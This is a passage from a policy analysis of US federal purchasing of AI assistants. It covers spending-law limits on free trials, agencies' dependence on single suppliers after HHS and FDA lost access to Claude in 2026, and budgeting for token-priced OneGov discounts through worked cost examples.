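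These cases suggest that an AI developer would have little chance of collecting payment for an informal trial. The agency would still break the law by accepting the service, even if the developer never billed it. GAO's finding that Treasury had broken the law did not depend on any of the four people there suing.

Accepting a company's online terms can also violate the Antideficiency Act, because the terms often require users to indemnify the company, meaning to cover its losses if a third party sues. The Justice Department's *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012) concluded that an official with authority to make contracts violates the act by agreeing to an unlimited indemnity, since the government could end up owing any amount. An employee without that authority does not violate the act by clicking "accept". OMB considered the problem common enough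 to send agency heads a memo about it, *Antideficiency Act Implications of Certain Online Terms of Service Agreements* (Werfel, 2013).

The program manager may therefore avoid the indemnity problem because they had no power to make a deal. But the agency may be unsure whether it can enforce the website's promises about its data. It could avoid most of these problems by having a contracting officer review the terms and issue a $0 order, or by getting a signed waiver before the trial begins.

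### Lawful but possibly unwise

GAO has avoided endorsing the free contracts it allowed. In its conference-planning opinion, it declined to judge whether they were wise and advised agencies to compare the value of the free service with the value of what they give the company. It also told them to watch for conflicts of interest, use an open and transparent selection process, and consider the cost to the government as a whole.

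Even a contract with a favorable legal opinion needs to be managed well. After GAO cleared the brokers' contracts, it reviewed their first year and reported in January 2007 that GSA needed to improve how it ran them.

GSA's AI offers do not clearly satisfy GAO's advice. GSA changed prices on an existing contract without a new competition, and it has not published a comparison of the free year with the cost of keeping the product afterward. Neither omission makes the offers illegal. Not getting renewal prices was probably the worse mistake, because GSA could have asked each developer for a second-year price before any agency started using its product, when the offer was easiest to refuse.

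## Dependence on one supplier after the discount ends

An agency that never got a renewal price in writing can still refuse a bad price if it is able to leave. It is locked in if leaving would cost more than staying. Some of the best evidence of how locked in agencies are comes from early 2026, when many had to stop using Claude at short notice for political reasons, months before the discounts ended.

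### Forms of lock-in

Technical lock-in arises when an agency's other systems depend on the supplier's product, for example because programmers have connected it to internal databases or stored work in a format only that product can read. Contractual lock-in comes from the terms of sale, such as a license that costs more to use on a rival's cloud, or a bundle discount that the agency loses if it drops one item. Behavioral lock-in develops as staff learn to get good answers from one assistant, keep their projects in it, and perhaps stop practicing the work it does for them.

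| Form | Chat products | Agents built on one company's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Usually weak, since the same question works in any assistant | Strong, since instructions, connections and tests all need redoing |
| Contractual | Weak for a standalone order, stronger in an office-software bundle | Depends on the cloud or platform contract underneath |
| Behavioral | Strong among regular users | Weaker among ordinary staff, but engineers' knowledge may be specific to the tools |

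Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University, thinks that the dollar offers may not have created traditional technical lock-in to a single product, but that behavioral lock-in already exists. At a webinar in August 2026, she said most people keep the product they have because moving is "such a pain," according to FedScoop. She also said she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account, because her projects were in it.

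Switching costs are small for each person but can still matter at renewal. If a regular user loses three hours of work moving to a new assistant, and an hour costs the agency $65, the move costs $195. That is slightly more than the $191 agencies used to pay for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise. Occasional users would lose much less, so the cost for a whole department depends on how many people use the product heavily.

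Lost skill is a different problem from dependence on one supplier. An agency whose staff no longer know how to summarize case files needs an AI assistant, but it can still switch suppliers.

Agents are harder to move to a new model than chatbots are. An employee can read a new chatbot's slightly different answer and adjust, but if an agent's new model writes a date in a different format, the next program in the chain may fail or carry on with the wrong date. The agency therefore has to rewrite its instructions for the new model, reconnect its databases and test every step again.

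### Microsoft's free upgrades and restrictive licenses

Microsoft made the most similar earlier offer. In August 2021, after a series of foreign cyberattacks on the government, President Biden met technology executives at the White House, and Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to improve federal security. ProPublica's Renee Dudley reported in November 2024 that the company carried out the pledge by giving existing government customers a free trial of its more expensive security products and sending consultants to install them. When the trials ended, many agencies, including the military services, began paying for the upgraded licenses.

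Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company had expected agencies to keep its products after the free trial, because replacing them would be costly and cumbersome. One compared the offer to a drug dealer's free samples. Microsoft replied that it was responding to an urgent request from the administration and that agencies were free to use other suppliers. Both accounts could be true. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, but they had worked on the offer, so their account is better evidence of Microsoft's motive than anything made public so far about the AI developers' motives. It does not show that agencies would have preferred another product.

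The precedent fits some AI offers better than others. Removing security software that runs across an agency's computers and accounts leaves a gap that attackers could use. Microsoft also already supplied the office software underneath. The same is true of its free year of Copilot, while a standalone chat account is easier to drop.

Software contracts can create dependence because an agency that cannot tell which products it is paying for will struggle to replace one of them. In January 2024, GAO reported that it could not determine which software products agencies used most, partly because vendors bundle several products into one license and agencies' records were inconsistent. The government was spending more than $100 billion a year on information technology at the time.

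In November 2024 GAO reported on restrictive software licenses, whose terms limit or penalize using the software in the cloud. Officials at five of the six agencies it examined said these terms had either raised costs, for instance by making an agency rebuy licenses it already owned, or narrowed their choice of cloud supplier. None of the six had complete guidance for identifying such terms and limiting their effects, and GAO made two recommendations to each agency.

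These findings matter for agencies that use models through a cloud contract. An agency could switch models on the same cloud fairly easily but still find it expensive to leave that cloud.

### The HHS award to Anthropic

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later claimed to need one particular assistant, which is unusual because it had several available. It made ChatGPT available to all its workers in autumn 2025 and added Claude two months later, in December. Alder reports in *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* that the deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, told staff to use either one, or to "ask both and compare the responses."

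On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. HHS's AI leaders received notice less than an hour after the president's post, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026). An HHS official told the paper that thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. On March 2, HHS emailed staff that they could no longer log in and should move to another approved product. A spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* that ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini "remain available for authorized mission-related use."

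The official told The Hill that people had lost their work and called the shutdown a waste of government resources, but agreed that equivalent tools existed. TechRadar reported in *Federal workers can access Claude AI again* (2026) that HHS employees regained access, along with their earlier conversations and data, after a federal court blocked the president's order. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that notices of the restored access went out by April 6. HHS had therefore worked for about five weeks without its general Claude accounts.

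The dollar offer was due to end on September 30, but Anthropic extended it by a month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On October 19, twelve days before the new deadline, HHS gave notice that it intended to award Anthropic a sole-source contract, meaning one without competition. HHS called this a "limited continuity of services award" to cover the time until it could hold a competition (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*).

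HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarization, data-analysis workflows, application access and administrative controls. ChatGPT and Gemini can do those things too, and HHS had sent its staff to both in March. The argument holds only because HHS defined the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment," which only Anthropic can provide. If agencies could always define their needs as continuing an existing contract, only the current supplier would qualify, and they would never have to open a renewal to competition.

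Tillipman told Alder that HHS appeared to admit in the notice that it depended on Claude. If switching had become too painful or expensive, she said, the department had negotiated poorly despite all the warnings. She also questioned whether such general services could justify a sole-source award. She thought HHS simply found a change inconvenient, which she said was "not a normal justification."

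Her argument has more legal support than she mentioned. Under the Competition in Contracting Act, an agency cannot use its own failure to plan ahead as a reason to skip competition. HHS knew the price was temporary when it accepted the offer, and Anthropic's extra month gave the agency more time to plan.

HHS could argue in its defense that a proper competition for so large a department takes months, and that a second abrupt shutdown within a year would be wasteful. Some staff also considered Claude clearly better. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, said in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* that Claude had "no substitute" for study reviews, regulatory writing and statistical programming. That would justify an award better than continuity would, but HHS would have had to name those tasks and show that the other products could not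 do them.

Google's 47-cent offer was still open on October 19, so HHS was prepared to pay Anthropic when it could have relied on a rival for almost nothing. Either Claude was worth the difference to HHS, or switching away from it was too much trouble. The notice does not show which, and economists studying the mainframe purchases of the 1970s and 1980s faced the same uncertainty.

HHS plans to replace the interim award with a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for placing orders as needs arise, and intends to sign with more than one company. The planned title is "HHS Enterprise Frontier SI Models and Advanced Features." Agencies now use "SI" instead of "AI" under a September 2026 executive order (FDA, 2026). In October it was unclear whether the competition for the agreement had started. Because several companies can win a place, Anthropic's head start will probably matter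 less for getting onto the agreement than for winning orders afterward, when staff ask for the product they know.

Eight days after the notice, GSA announced its new discount on Claude, which gave HHS another way to keep the product. No news outlet appears to have reported the value or length of the sole-source award, or whether HHS signed it.

### Moving Elsa from Claude to Gemini

The FDA's switch from Claude to Gemini was technically harder, but the agency finished it within about ten weeks. Its assistant, Elsa, launched in June 2025 for all staff, including the scientists who review drug applications. Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, explain that the consulting firm Deloitte built Elsa to search the agency's documents, pick out relevant passages and give them to the model with a prepared prompt. The search system and prompts were tuned to Claude,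 and Elsa ran on Amazon's government cloud.

Chew, a lawyer, and Yang, a consultant, were writing for companies that submit drug applications. They warned that the FDA would have to re-engineer and recheck the whole chain, and might have to change clouds as well. They also saw a legal risk if the FDA used Claude for one part of a review and Gemini for another, because the official record could then contain inconsistent analysis, which a company might use to challenge the decision in court.

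The FDA did have a head start, because Gemini was already available inside Elsa when the ban came. By March 2, an internal website had a banner notifying staff that Gemini would become the main model. On May 6 the FDA announced Elsa 4.0, running on a secure Google cloud, so the agency had also changed clouds, as Chew and Yang had thought it might. The release came 68 days after the president's order, which the court had blocked by then.

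Sixty-eight days is only a rough measure of how long the migration took. The FDA had begun adding Gemini earlier, and the new version also included features unrelated to the switch, such as dictation and chart-making. The agency did not say when Elsa stopped using Claude.

The FDA has also not published the cost of switching from Claude to Gemini. A full figure would include the contractors' work, the move between clouds, new security and accuracy checks, and staff time. The employee who spoke to NOTUS said that the FDA had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and that the change would "wipe out 18 months of efforts." That was probably an overstatement, since someone who has learned to describe a clinical study to Claude can also describe it to Gemini. The employee's more serious complaint was that Gemini was worse at analyzing complex scientific reports. This was one person's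 view in the first days of the change, but the FDA has not published a comparison of how well the two models help reviewers.

The two cases suggest that HHS mainly lacked time in October. The FDA, which is part of HHS, had rebuilt a customized system around another company's model in about ten weeks, while HHS said it could not replace a general chat product even though its staff already had alternatives. The FDA's migration shows that leaving Claude was feasible, but it is weak evidence that leaving was worthwhile, because the FDA might have preferred to stay if asked.

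The FDA may find it harder to move Elsa to another supplier next time. It merged more than 40 data sources into a new platform and began connecting Elsa to it, and staff can now create custom agents. If those agents rely on Google's tools, the FDA will have to rebuild them to leave Google. The agency has not said how easily the agents could be moved.

### How other agencies fared

The ban's effect on other agencies varied widely depending on what they had built. At the Treasury Department, about 100 engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code. A spokesman said in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* that the engineers' switch to OpenAI's and Google's tools had "proceeded easily." He was defending a decision by his department's secretary, but the claim is plausible because an engineer can open the same code in a different assistant.

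StateChat, the internal chatbot used by thousands of State Department employees, ran on several companies' models. A person with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the ban had validated that design. The Office of Personnel Management had barely begun using Claude and expected no effect on its work. NASA's disclosures listed two chatbots, one of them still planned, that used a particular version of Claude, and it was unclear whether either had a backup model.

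Military systems were the hardest to change. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months to remove what was already embedded in military platforms. Less than two weeks earlier, an official had conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. The admission is more credible because the official was criticizing Anthropic at the time.

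### Whether agencies keep their leverage at renewal

In a paper published in March 2026, Tillipman argued that an agency has the most bargaining power before it adopts a product, when it can refuse without losing anything. In her view, a nominal price makes adoption look exciting and low in risk, so the agency doesn't use that power to get good terms. Its staff then build their work around the product, and by the time the discount ends, the supplier knows that leaving would be disruptive. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. She advised agencies to use the promotional period to secure terms and build "the capacity to walk away."

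An agency that does not renew its contract may not stop its staff from using the product. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools their organization had not approved. Employees who lose a familiar assistant could turn to personal accounts, where the agency has no control over its data. The supplier can expect officials to worry about this when they negotiate.

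At the same August webinar, GSA's Laura Stanton attributed the loss of leverage to agencies buying separately, on different terms, and said central negotiation lets the government use its full buying power. She and Tillipman can both be right, because Stanton was talking about the size of the purchase and Tillipman about its timing, and even a very large buyer bargains badly if it already depends on the supplier.

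The autumn's prices partly support each view. OpenAI and Anthropic discounted their tokens steeply and Google kept its 47-cent price, which the companies would have had little reason to do if they thought agencies were trapped. But OpenAI and Anthropic set the standard prices from which they calculate their discounts, and an agency that paid a dollar last year now has a substantial bill. Tillipman's claim seems too strong for the government as a whole, which can still make several developers compete for its business. It describes HHS well, because HHS is a single department with a deadline twelve days away and has not completed a competition.

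One reply to her is that agencies can use several suppliers at once, which the dollar prices made easy. At HHS, this meant staff had other products to use when Claude became unavailable in March. But it did not produce competition in October, probably because each regular user had settled on a favorite. A second product gives a department leverage only if the department is willing to move people to it.

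OpenAI and Anthropic also let their first offers expire without automatic renewal. This protects an agency from an unexpected bill and makes it decide whether the product is worth paying for. But a fixed end date creates an emergency for an agency that hasn't prepared. A one-dollar order requires almost no competition, while renewing at a much higher price usually requires substantial competition. The agency therefore faces the full purchasing rules for the first time when its staff already depend on the product.

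Shared platforms such as StateChat and GSA's USAi give agencies better protection against dependence on one model supplier, because officials can replace the model without changing the interface employees are used to. But agencies can also come to depend on the platform's suppliers. StateChat relies on Palantir software, and Elsa now runs in Google's cloud. An agency that owns its interface, prompts and test cases is in a stronger position than one that rents them along with the model.

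Model prices may also fall, but the current supplier would keep its advantage. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, a supplier whose seats cost $60 a year to serve can charge nearly $110 if switching costs the agency $50. If the cost of serving a seat drops to $20, the most the supplier can charge falls to about $70. The agency pays less, but it still pays the extra $50 for being locked in. Cheaper models would reduce that $50 only if they also made switching easier, for instance by rewriting the agency's prompts and code for a new supplier.

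### Terms that make it easier to leave

Tillipman proposes binding prices after the promotion, limits on how pilots are structured, tracking of dependency, and public disclosure of all these terms as a condition of joining OneGov. OMB's purchasing rules also tell agencies to guard against lock-in. The offers' published terms include only some of the protections that would help an agency leave.

| Term | Which deals contain it |
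|---|---|
| Renewal price fixed in advance | None of the first chat offers published one. Google required renewal at a per-user price without stating it. OpenAI's 2026 offer fixes a percentage discount through 2028 |
| No automatic renewal | OpenAI's first offer. Access under Anthropic's simply ended |
| No minimum purchase | OpenAI's and Anthropic's metered offers |
| Export of data, prompts and saved projects | No OneGov announcement appears to promise it |
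| A wind-down period before access ends | No OneGov announcement appears to promise it |
| Tracking of dependency | No OneGov announcement appears to require it |

A supplier that has promised a fixed renewal price cannot raise it, even if staff have grown attached to the product. The percentage discount in OpenAI's new offer is weaker protection, because it limits what an agency pays only if the standard price does not rise. The lack of a minimum purchase helps more, because an agency can gradually cut its use of ChatGPT or Claude while it tries another product, and pay each supplier only for what it uses.

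The March shutdown showed why contracts should provide for data export and a wind-down period. HHS employees got their conversations back because the data had survived and a court had intervened, but neither gives an agency a right to a usable copy of its work. A clause could require the supplier to hand over saved projects, prompts and files in a common format, and to keep accounts readable for, say, 90 days after the contract ends. Even exported prompts may work poorly on another model if they were tuned to the old one, as the FDA had to consider with Elsa.

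Agencies can track their dependence on a supplier without its agreement, but their records are poor. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it thought was almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers. Some uses are indirect. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI that reached Claude through Amazon's cloud, so a search of the department's contracts for Anthropic's name could easily miss it.

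A useful record would show which systems use which model, under which contract, and what could replace that model. HHS began compiling something similar only after the ban. In early March, its AI office told the technology chiefs of its divisions to concentrate on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives." More than seven months later, the department announced that it had no alternative to Claude.

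## Paying for AI by the token from annual appropriations

The one-dollar offers for ChatGPT and Claude ended in autumn 2026, and agencies that kept either product began paying for the tokens their staff used. The discounts are large, but the bill now depends on how thousands of employees use the products. Agencies pay it from a fixed appropriation, which they can often commit only within a single fiscal year. An employee who has an automated agent process many long documents spends some of that money without signing anything.

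### The second round of OneGov offers

Under the agreement that GSA announced on September 10, agencies get 50 percent off token-based use of ChatGPT models for 27 months from October 1, 2026. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that the new price replaced the one-dollar offer, which ended on September 30. Agencies therefore had less than three weeks after the announcement to find the money.

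Anthropic's 40 percent discount, announced on October 27, covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and programming access. It runs until January 31, 2029, according to *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026).

Google kept its nominal price. The 47-cent Gemini offer expired on Sunday, November 15, and GSA's website didn't show the extension to February 28, 2027 until the following Tuesday, Will reported. The offer also includes 20 percent off the list price of Google's own cloud services. GSA's price list of November 25 still had no metered price for Gemini.

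| Product | Price | Runs until | Minimum purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% off tokens, no license fee | December 31, 2028 | None |
| Claude | 40% off tokens | January 31, 2029 | None |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027 | The 47-cent fee |
| USAi | Platform fee plus the cost of usage | Not stated | Not stated |

The discounts don't apply to every purchase. OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* limits the 50 percent discount to "eligible first-party usage," which probably means usage that OpenAI itself bills for. An agency that uses an OpenAI model inside another company's product should check whether it qualifies before budgeting for half price. OpenAI also charges the standard rate for Daybreak Red, its service for advanced vulnerability research, although the more basic Daybreak Blue is half price. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership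 with GSA* (2026) applies the discount to direct purchases immediately and to purchases through cloud providers "in the coming months." An agency that already buys Claude through a cloud provider may therefore have to wait for the discount.

Anthropic estimates that its discounts will save the government $1 billion. If it measured the saving against standard prices, a 40 percent discount implies that governments, including state and local ones, would use $2.5 billion of Claude at those prices and pay $1.5 billion, or about $670 million a year over 27 months. Anthropic has not published its method, and the estimate may be optimistic. But agencies had been getting Claude for a dollar, so even a small fraction of that would be a new kind of expense for them.

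### USAi's fees

GSA's shared platform, USAi, became a paid service at about the same time. On September 1, GSA updated its website to show that USAi now costs a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs," MeriTalk reported. Will (2026) asked GSA for figures for the article *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, but GSA gave none. In October the USAi website still listed the rates as "currently being established," and GSA's November price list gave the same formula without figures.

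GSA's fiscal 2027 budget document gave agencies some warning, as it included a plan to recover USAi's costs from its users. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in May that his office was still working out how large a team the platform needed. He also said that a central challenge was pricing AI access when usage varies so widely, according to MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027*.

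The platform fee pays for work that each agency would otherwise do. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, told a webinar that GSA handles the buying and testing and saves agencies a security approval process that can take months, Bracken reported. He said GSA still meant to pass on the OneGov savings. USAi could therefore be good value for a small agency with few contracting staff, but agencies can't tell until GSA publishes the fee. They also pay for usage, so they have the same forecasting problem as when they buy from the developer.

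### What a percentage discount fixes

An agency promised half off a standard price of $5 per million tokens pays $2.50. If the developer raises its standard price to $6, the agency pays $3, and the developer has still kept its promise. The developer can also leave the old model's price unchanged, charge more for its next model, and then withdraw the old one. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), GSA's announcement and online summary give no price per token and do not identify the list price that OpenAI discounts.

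For the same reason, 50 percent off one model is not necessarily a better deal than 40 percent off another. A 40 percent discount on a standard price of $4 per million tokens gives a price of $2.40. The number of tokens each model needs for the same job also matters, since a model that writes long intermediate reasoning can cost more even at a lower price per token.

With a percentage discount, unlike a fixed price, the agency automatically pays less when the standard price falls. The savings could be large. The cost of running a given level of AI capability was falling roughly tenfold a year, according to an October 2026 McKinsey report cited in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026). Total bills have still risen because usage has grown faster. The best term for an agency would combine the percentage discount with a maximum dollar price for a stated level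 of model. The public summaries of the two agreements mention no such maximum.

Bot Mutiny found that GSA's summary of the OpenAI agreement lists "most-favored pricing protections." Such a clause generally requires a seller to give the buyer terms at least as good as those it gives comparable customers. If OpenAI offered a similar customer 60 percent off, the government could ask for the same discount. The clause would not protect the government if OpenAI raised its prices for everyone.

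The clause's value depends on which customers count as comparable, and the summary does not define them. Companies that get the deepest discounts usually commit to spending a large amount, while federal agencies have not committed to spending anything. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a bank with a $100 million commitment is not comparable to an agency.

The ordinary schedule rules offer limited help. The price-reduction clause in some schedule contracts protects the government only when the seller changes the discount it gives a benchmark customer or class of customers named in the contract, according to *GSA Pricing Strategy* by the consultancy USFCR. Other contracts replace the clause with monthly reporting of actual sales prices, according to USFCR's *How GSA Schedule Pricing Changed*. GSA can then see what agencies have paid and use the data in negotiations, but the reporting itself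 does not lower prices.

The end dates create another budgeting problem. The federal fiscal year begins on October 1, so OpenAI's discount covers all of fiscal 2027 and 2028 but only the first quarter of fiscal 2029. If no new discount replaced it, the agency's cost per token would double after that quarter.

### The spending limits

Under the Antideficiency Act, 31 U.S.C. 1341 bars federal employees from committing the government to spend more than Congress has appropriated or, unless another law allows it, to pay before Congress has appropriated the money. Section 1517 also bars them from exceeding the portions in which OMB releases the money or the limits in their agency's own regulations. An agency can therefore break the law in February with half its annual appropriation unspent. GAO's *Antideficiency Act* says GAO will notify Congress if an agency fails to report a violation GAO has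 found.

Exceeding an internal AI budget is not automatically a violation. If an office planned to spend $1.8 million on tokens and spends $2 million, it can usually cover the difference from other money in the same account, as long as Congress made the account available for that purpose. A violation occurs when total spending exceeds the legally binding limit. Small agencies that fund all their operations from a single modest account are at greater risk.

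Under 31 U.S.C. 1501, an agency records an obligation when it has written evidence of a binding agreement. The OneGov agreements set prices but require no purchases, so GSA does not commit any agency's money by signing them. An agency incurs an obligation when it places its own order, and if the order is for a fixed amount, it records that amount then.

An open-ended order is riskier. If the contracting officer has agreed to pay for whatever the staff use, the agency owes more with every question they ask, whether or not the finance office has recorded the debt. Recording the bill at the end of the month is too late if the staff have already used more than the agency can pay for. The agency needs either a limit in the order or enough money set aside to cover the most its staff could use.

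### Needs that cross fiscal years

The bona fide needs rule, in 31 U.S.C. 1502, ties an appropriation to the period for which Congress provided it. An agency may use fiscal 2027 money only for genuine needs of fiscal 2027, though the supplier may bill for them later. Without the rule, agencies could spend leftover money each September on things they might want years later, and Congress would lose control of spending in those years.

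Tokens would normally count as a need of the year in which staff use them. But Congress has relaxed the rule for severable services, which can be divided into parts that are each useful on their own. Access to a chatbot almost certainly qualifies, since each answer is useful without the next. Under 41 U.S.C. 3902, a civilian agency may pay for a whole contract for such services with money from the fiscal year in which the contract starts, even if it ends in the next fiscal year, as long as it lasts no more than a year. The Defense Department has a similar power.

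An agency could therefore place an order on July 1, 2027, for service through June 30, 2028, and pay for it entirely from its fiscal 2027 appropriation. It generally could not use one year's appropriation to pay for all 27 months of the OpenAI discount. An agency has more freedom if Congress has made its money available for several years.

An agency that sets aside too much money may also lose the chance to spend it on other needs. Suppose it commits $1.8 million from a one-year appropriation and uses $1.2 million. If it notices in June, it can cancel the unused commitment and spend the $600,000 on something else. By November the appropriation has expired, and the agency can use the leftover only to adjust or pay old obligations, which it may do for five years after the expiration. Finance officers therefore have reason to avoid both a shortage and a large reserve, which is hard with metered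 services.

Congress often fails to pass the regular appropriations by October 1 and usually passes a continuing resolution instead. This stopgap law funds agencies for weeks or months at about the previous year's rate and generally bars new activities. An agency that used ChatGPT the year before has a good argument that its use is not a new activity. But the resolution contains no extra money for a product that used to cost a dollar, so the agency has to cut other spending to pay for tokens.

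Agencies generally prepare their budget requests more than a year before the fiscal year starts, so they did most of their planning for fiscal 2027 when the dollar offers were new and no one had announced a token price.

If Congress passes no funding at all, agencies generally can't make new commitments except for emergencies and other work that the law allows to continue. Under an open-ended order, every question to a chatbot could create a new commitment. An order fully funded with the previous year's money could continue, though many of its users would be on furlough.

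### Ways to buy a metered service

An agency can limit its exposure through the form of the order. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Committed at the start | If staff use more than planned | If staff use less than planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid credits | The price of the credits | Access stops until the agency buys more | Credits may expire |
| Not-to-exceed order | Usually the full ceiling | The supplier can stop work at the ceiling | The agency can release the balance, if it acts in time |
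| Incremental funding | The first portion | The agency adds the next portion early, or access stops | The agency delays or reduces the next portion |
| Fixed seats | The price of every seat | The supplier bears the cost, subject to any usage limits | The agency pays for idle seats |

Spending is simplest to control with prepaid credits, since staff can't use credits the agency hasn't bought. But federal law generally forbids agencies from paying for services before receiving them (31 U.S.C. 3324). The contracting officer has to find an exception that applies, such as the one that allows limited advance payments for commercial services. An agency would also find it hard to defend buying three years' worth of credits as a need of the year whose appropriation paid for them.

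With a not-to-exceed order, the agency pays each month for what it has used, up to a ceiling. This suits an uncertain workload better than credits do, because the agency pays nothing for capacity it doesn't use. The order should state that the supplier has no right to payment above the ceiling, and the supplier must be able to cut off access when the agency reaches it. If the order gives an "estimated" amount instead of a ceiling, the agency may have to pay for everything its staff use.

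Incremental funding works well under a stopgap law, when an agency may have only seven weeks of money at a time. It means more paperwork, and officials must check that their agency's rules allow it for a commercial order. They must also ensure that the supplier's duty to provide the service and the agency's duty to pay both end when the money already added to the order runs out. An agency can place an order before its appropriation arrives if the order takes effect only once funds are available.

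Fixed per-seat pricing gives the most predictable bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic have based their new OneGov discounts on tokens. An agency that wants a flat price would have to negotiate one separately, and the supplier would probably want limits on heavy use.

For most departments, a not-to-exceed order with funds added each quarter seems the best compromise. It limits the legal risk without tying up a year's money in October, but it works only if someone compares actual use with the plan.

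### A year's budget for 10,000 people

This example uses assumed figures. An agency pays $2.50 per million tokens after the discount. It has 9,500 light users, who each use 1 million tokens a month, and 500 heavy users, who each use 100 million. The light users cost $23,750 a month and the heavy users $125,000. The total is $148,750 a month, or $1.785 million for the fiscal year, and the agency sets aside exactly that amount.

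For the first three months, spending follows the plan and the agency uses $446,250. In January the heavy users double their consumption, and the monthly bill rises to $273,750. At that rate the remaining $1,338,750 lasts 4.9 months and runs out around May 28, with four months of the fiscal year left. Keeping the service running until September 30 would bring the year's total to $2.91 million, $1.125 million more than planned.

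A modest change in how people use AI could cause this. An agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a simple chatbot question, according to the McKinsey figures in Blake's summary. If agents used 10 times as many, the heavy users would double their consumption by giving about 11 percent of their ordinary chatbot tasks to agents. Anthropic says that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. New customers probably account for much of that growth, so it doesn't show how fast an existing user's consumption rises, but it makes a steady monthly total look like a poor assumption.

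At the old ChatGPT Enterprise price of $191 a year, 10,000 seats would cost $1.91 million. That is $125,000 more than the original token budget and $1 million less than the bill after heavy use doubles. Tokens are cheaper only if the forecast is nearly right, because seats would cost less if heavy use ran just 8.4 percent above plan all year.

Individual users vary widely around the average. A light user costs $30 a year in tokens and a heavy user $3,000, and the two pricing methods cost the same for someone who uses about 6.4 million tokens a month. Ideally, the agency would buy seats for its heavy users and tokens for everyone else. A supplier is unlikely to agree to this without a usage limit, because it would be selling $3,000 of discounted tokens for the $191 price of a seat.

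An overrun can also become a legal problem well before May. If OMB released this money in four equal portions and the agency had no other funds in the account, the second portion would run out around February 18. In practice, each portion usually covers a whole account, so savings elsewhere in the account would often hide the problem for a while.

### Quotas, alerts and cheaper models

GSA warns buyers that usage costs can grow quickly and advises them to set usage limits and regularly review consumption reports. OpenAI promises guidance on managing costs along with its spending controls. The table shows how some possible controls and a price increase, each starting in January, would affect the same agency.

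| What changes | Monthly bill | Total for the year | When $1.785 million runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $148,750 | $1.785 million | End of September |
| Heavy use doubles | $273,750 | $2.91 million | About May 28 |
| Heavy use doubles, with a quota of 120 million tokens per user | $173,750 | $2.01 million | About August 22 |
| Heavy use doubles, with 60% of all tokens on a $0.50 model | $142,350 | $1.73 million | It lasts the year |
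| Standard price rises 20%, use as planned | $178,500 | $2.05 million | Mid-August |

Only a quota of 100 million tokens per heavy user would keep this agency within its budget without other changes. But it would block half of what those users now want to do, and some of that work may be worth more than it costs. A quota works better when managers can see how much money is left and raise the quota for a particular project.

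An early spending alert lets an agency make much smaller cuts. An alert at 75 percent of the annual budget would arrive around April 8. To make the remaining money last, the agency would then have to cut each heavy user to about 43 million tokens a month, less than half the original allowance. An alert when any month's spending exceeds the plan by 10 percent would arrive around January 19, when the agency could still let each heavy user keep about 93 million tokens a month. The second alert is just as easy to set up, so an agency has little reason to rely on the first.

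Switching to cheaper models can save the most without turning work away. In the table, a smaller model at $0.50 per million tokens handles 60 percent of the volume, which more than offsets the doubling, and moving 57 percent would be enough. The calculation assumes that the smaller model needs no more tokens than the larger one. If it needed twice as many because staff had to repeat failed requests, the agency would spend $2.02 million over the year and still run short.

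The savings also depend on whose default model changes. If the agency changed the default only for light users and moved the same 60 percent of their tokens, it would save $11,400 a month, or 4 percent of the higher bill. Most of the cost probably comes from automated work through the API, where an engineer picks the model in the software and the chat product's default doesn't apply. The agency would need to review those programs one by one.

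An agency can also protect light users by giving them a separate order. If everyone shares one order, 500 heavy users can use up the money and leave the other 9,500 without an assistant in May. With their own $285,000 order, the light users would keep access until September. The heavy users' order would run out in the middle of May, about two weeks sooner than the combined one.

An agency needs both a spending ceiling in the contract and a technical cutoff. The cutoff is not enough by itself because an administrator can change it, and it does not alone determine what the agency owes. Usage data can also arrive late. At the higher rate in the example, staff would spend about $27,000 during a three-day delay, so the cutoff should be at least that much below the ceiling.

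### Evidence from agencies so far

No federal agency appears to have reported an overrun on metered frontier AI or published results from using a quota. This is weak evidence that agencies are controlling their spending, because by early December OpenAI's new price had been in effect for only about two months and Anthropic's for about one. The agency in the example above would still have been exactly on budget then.

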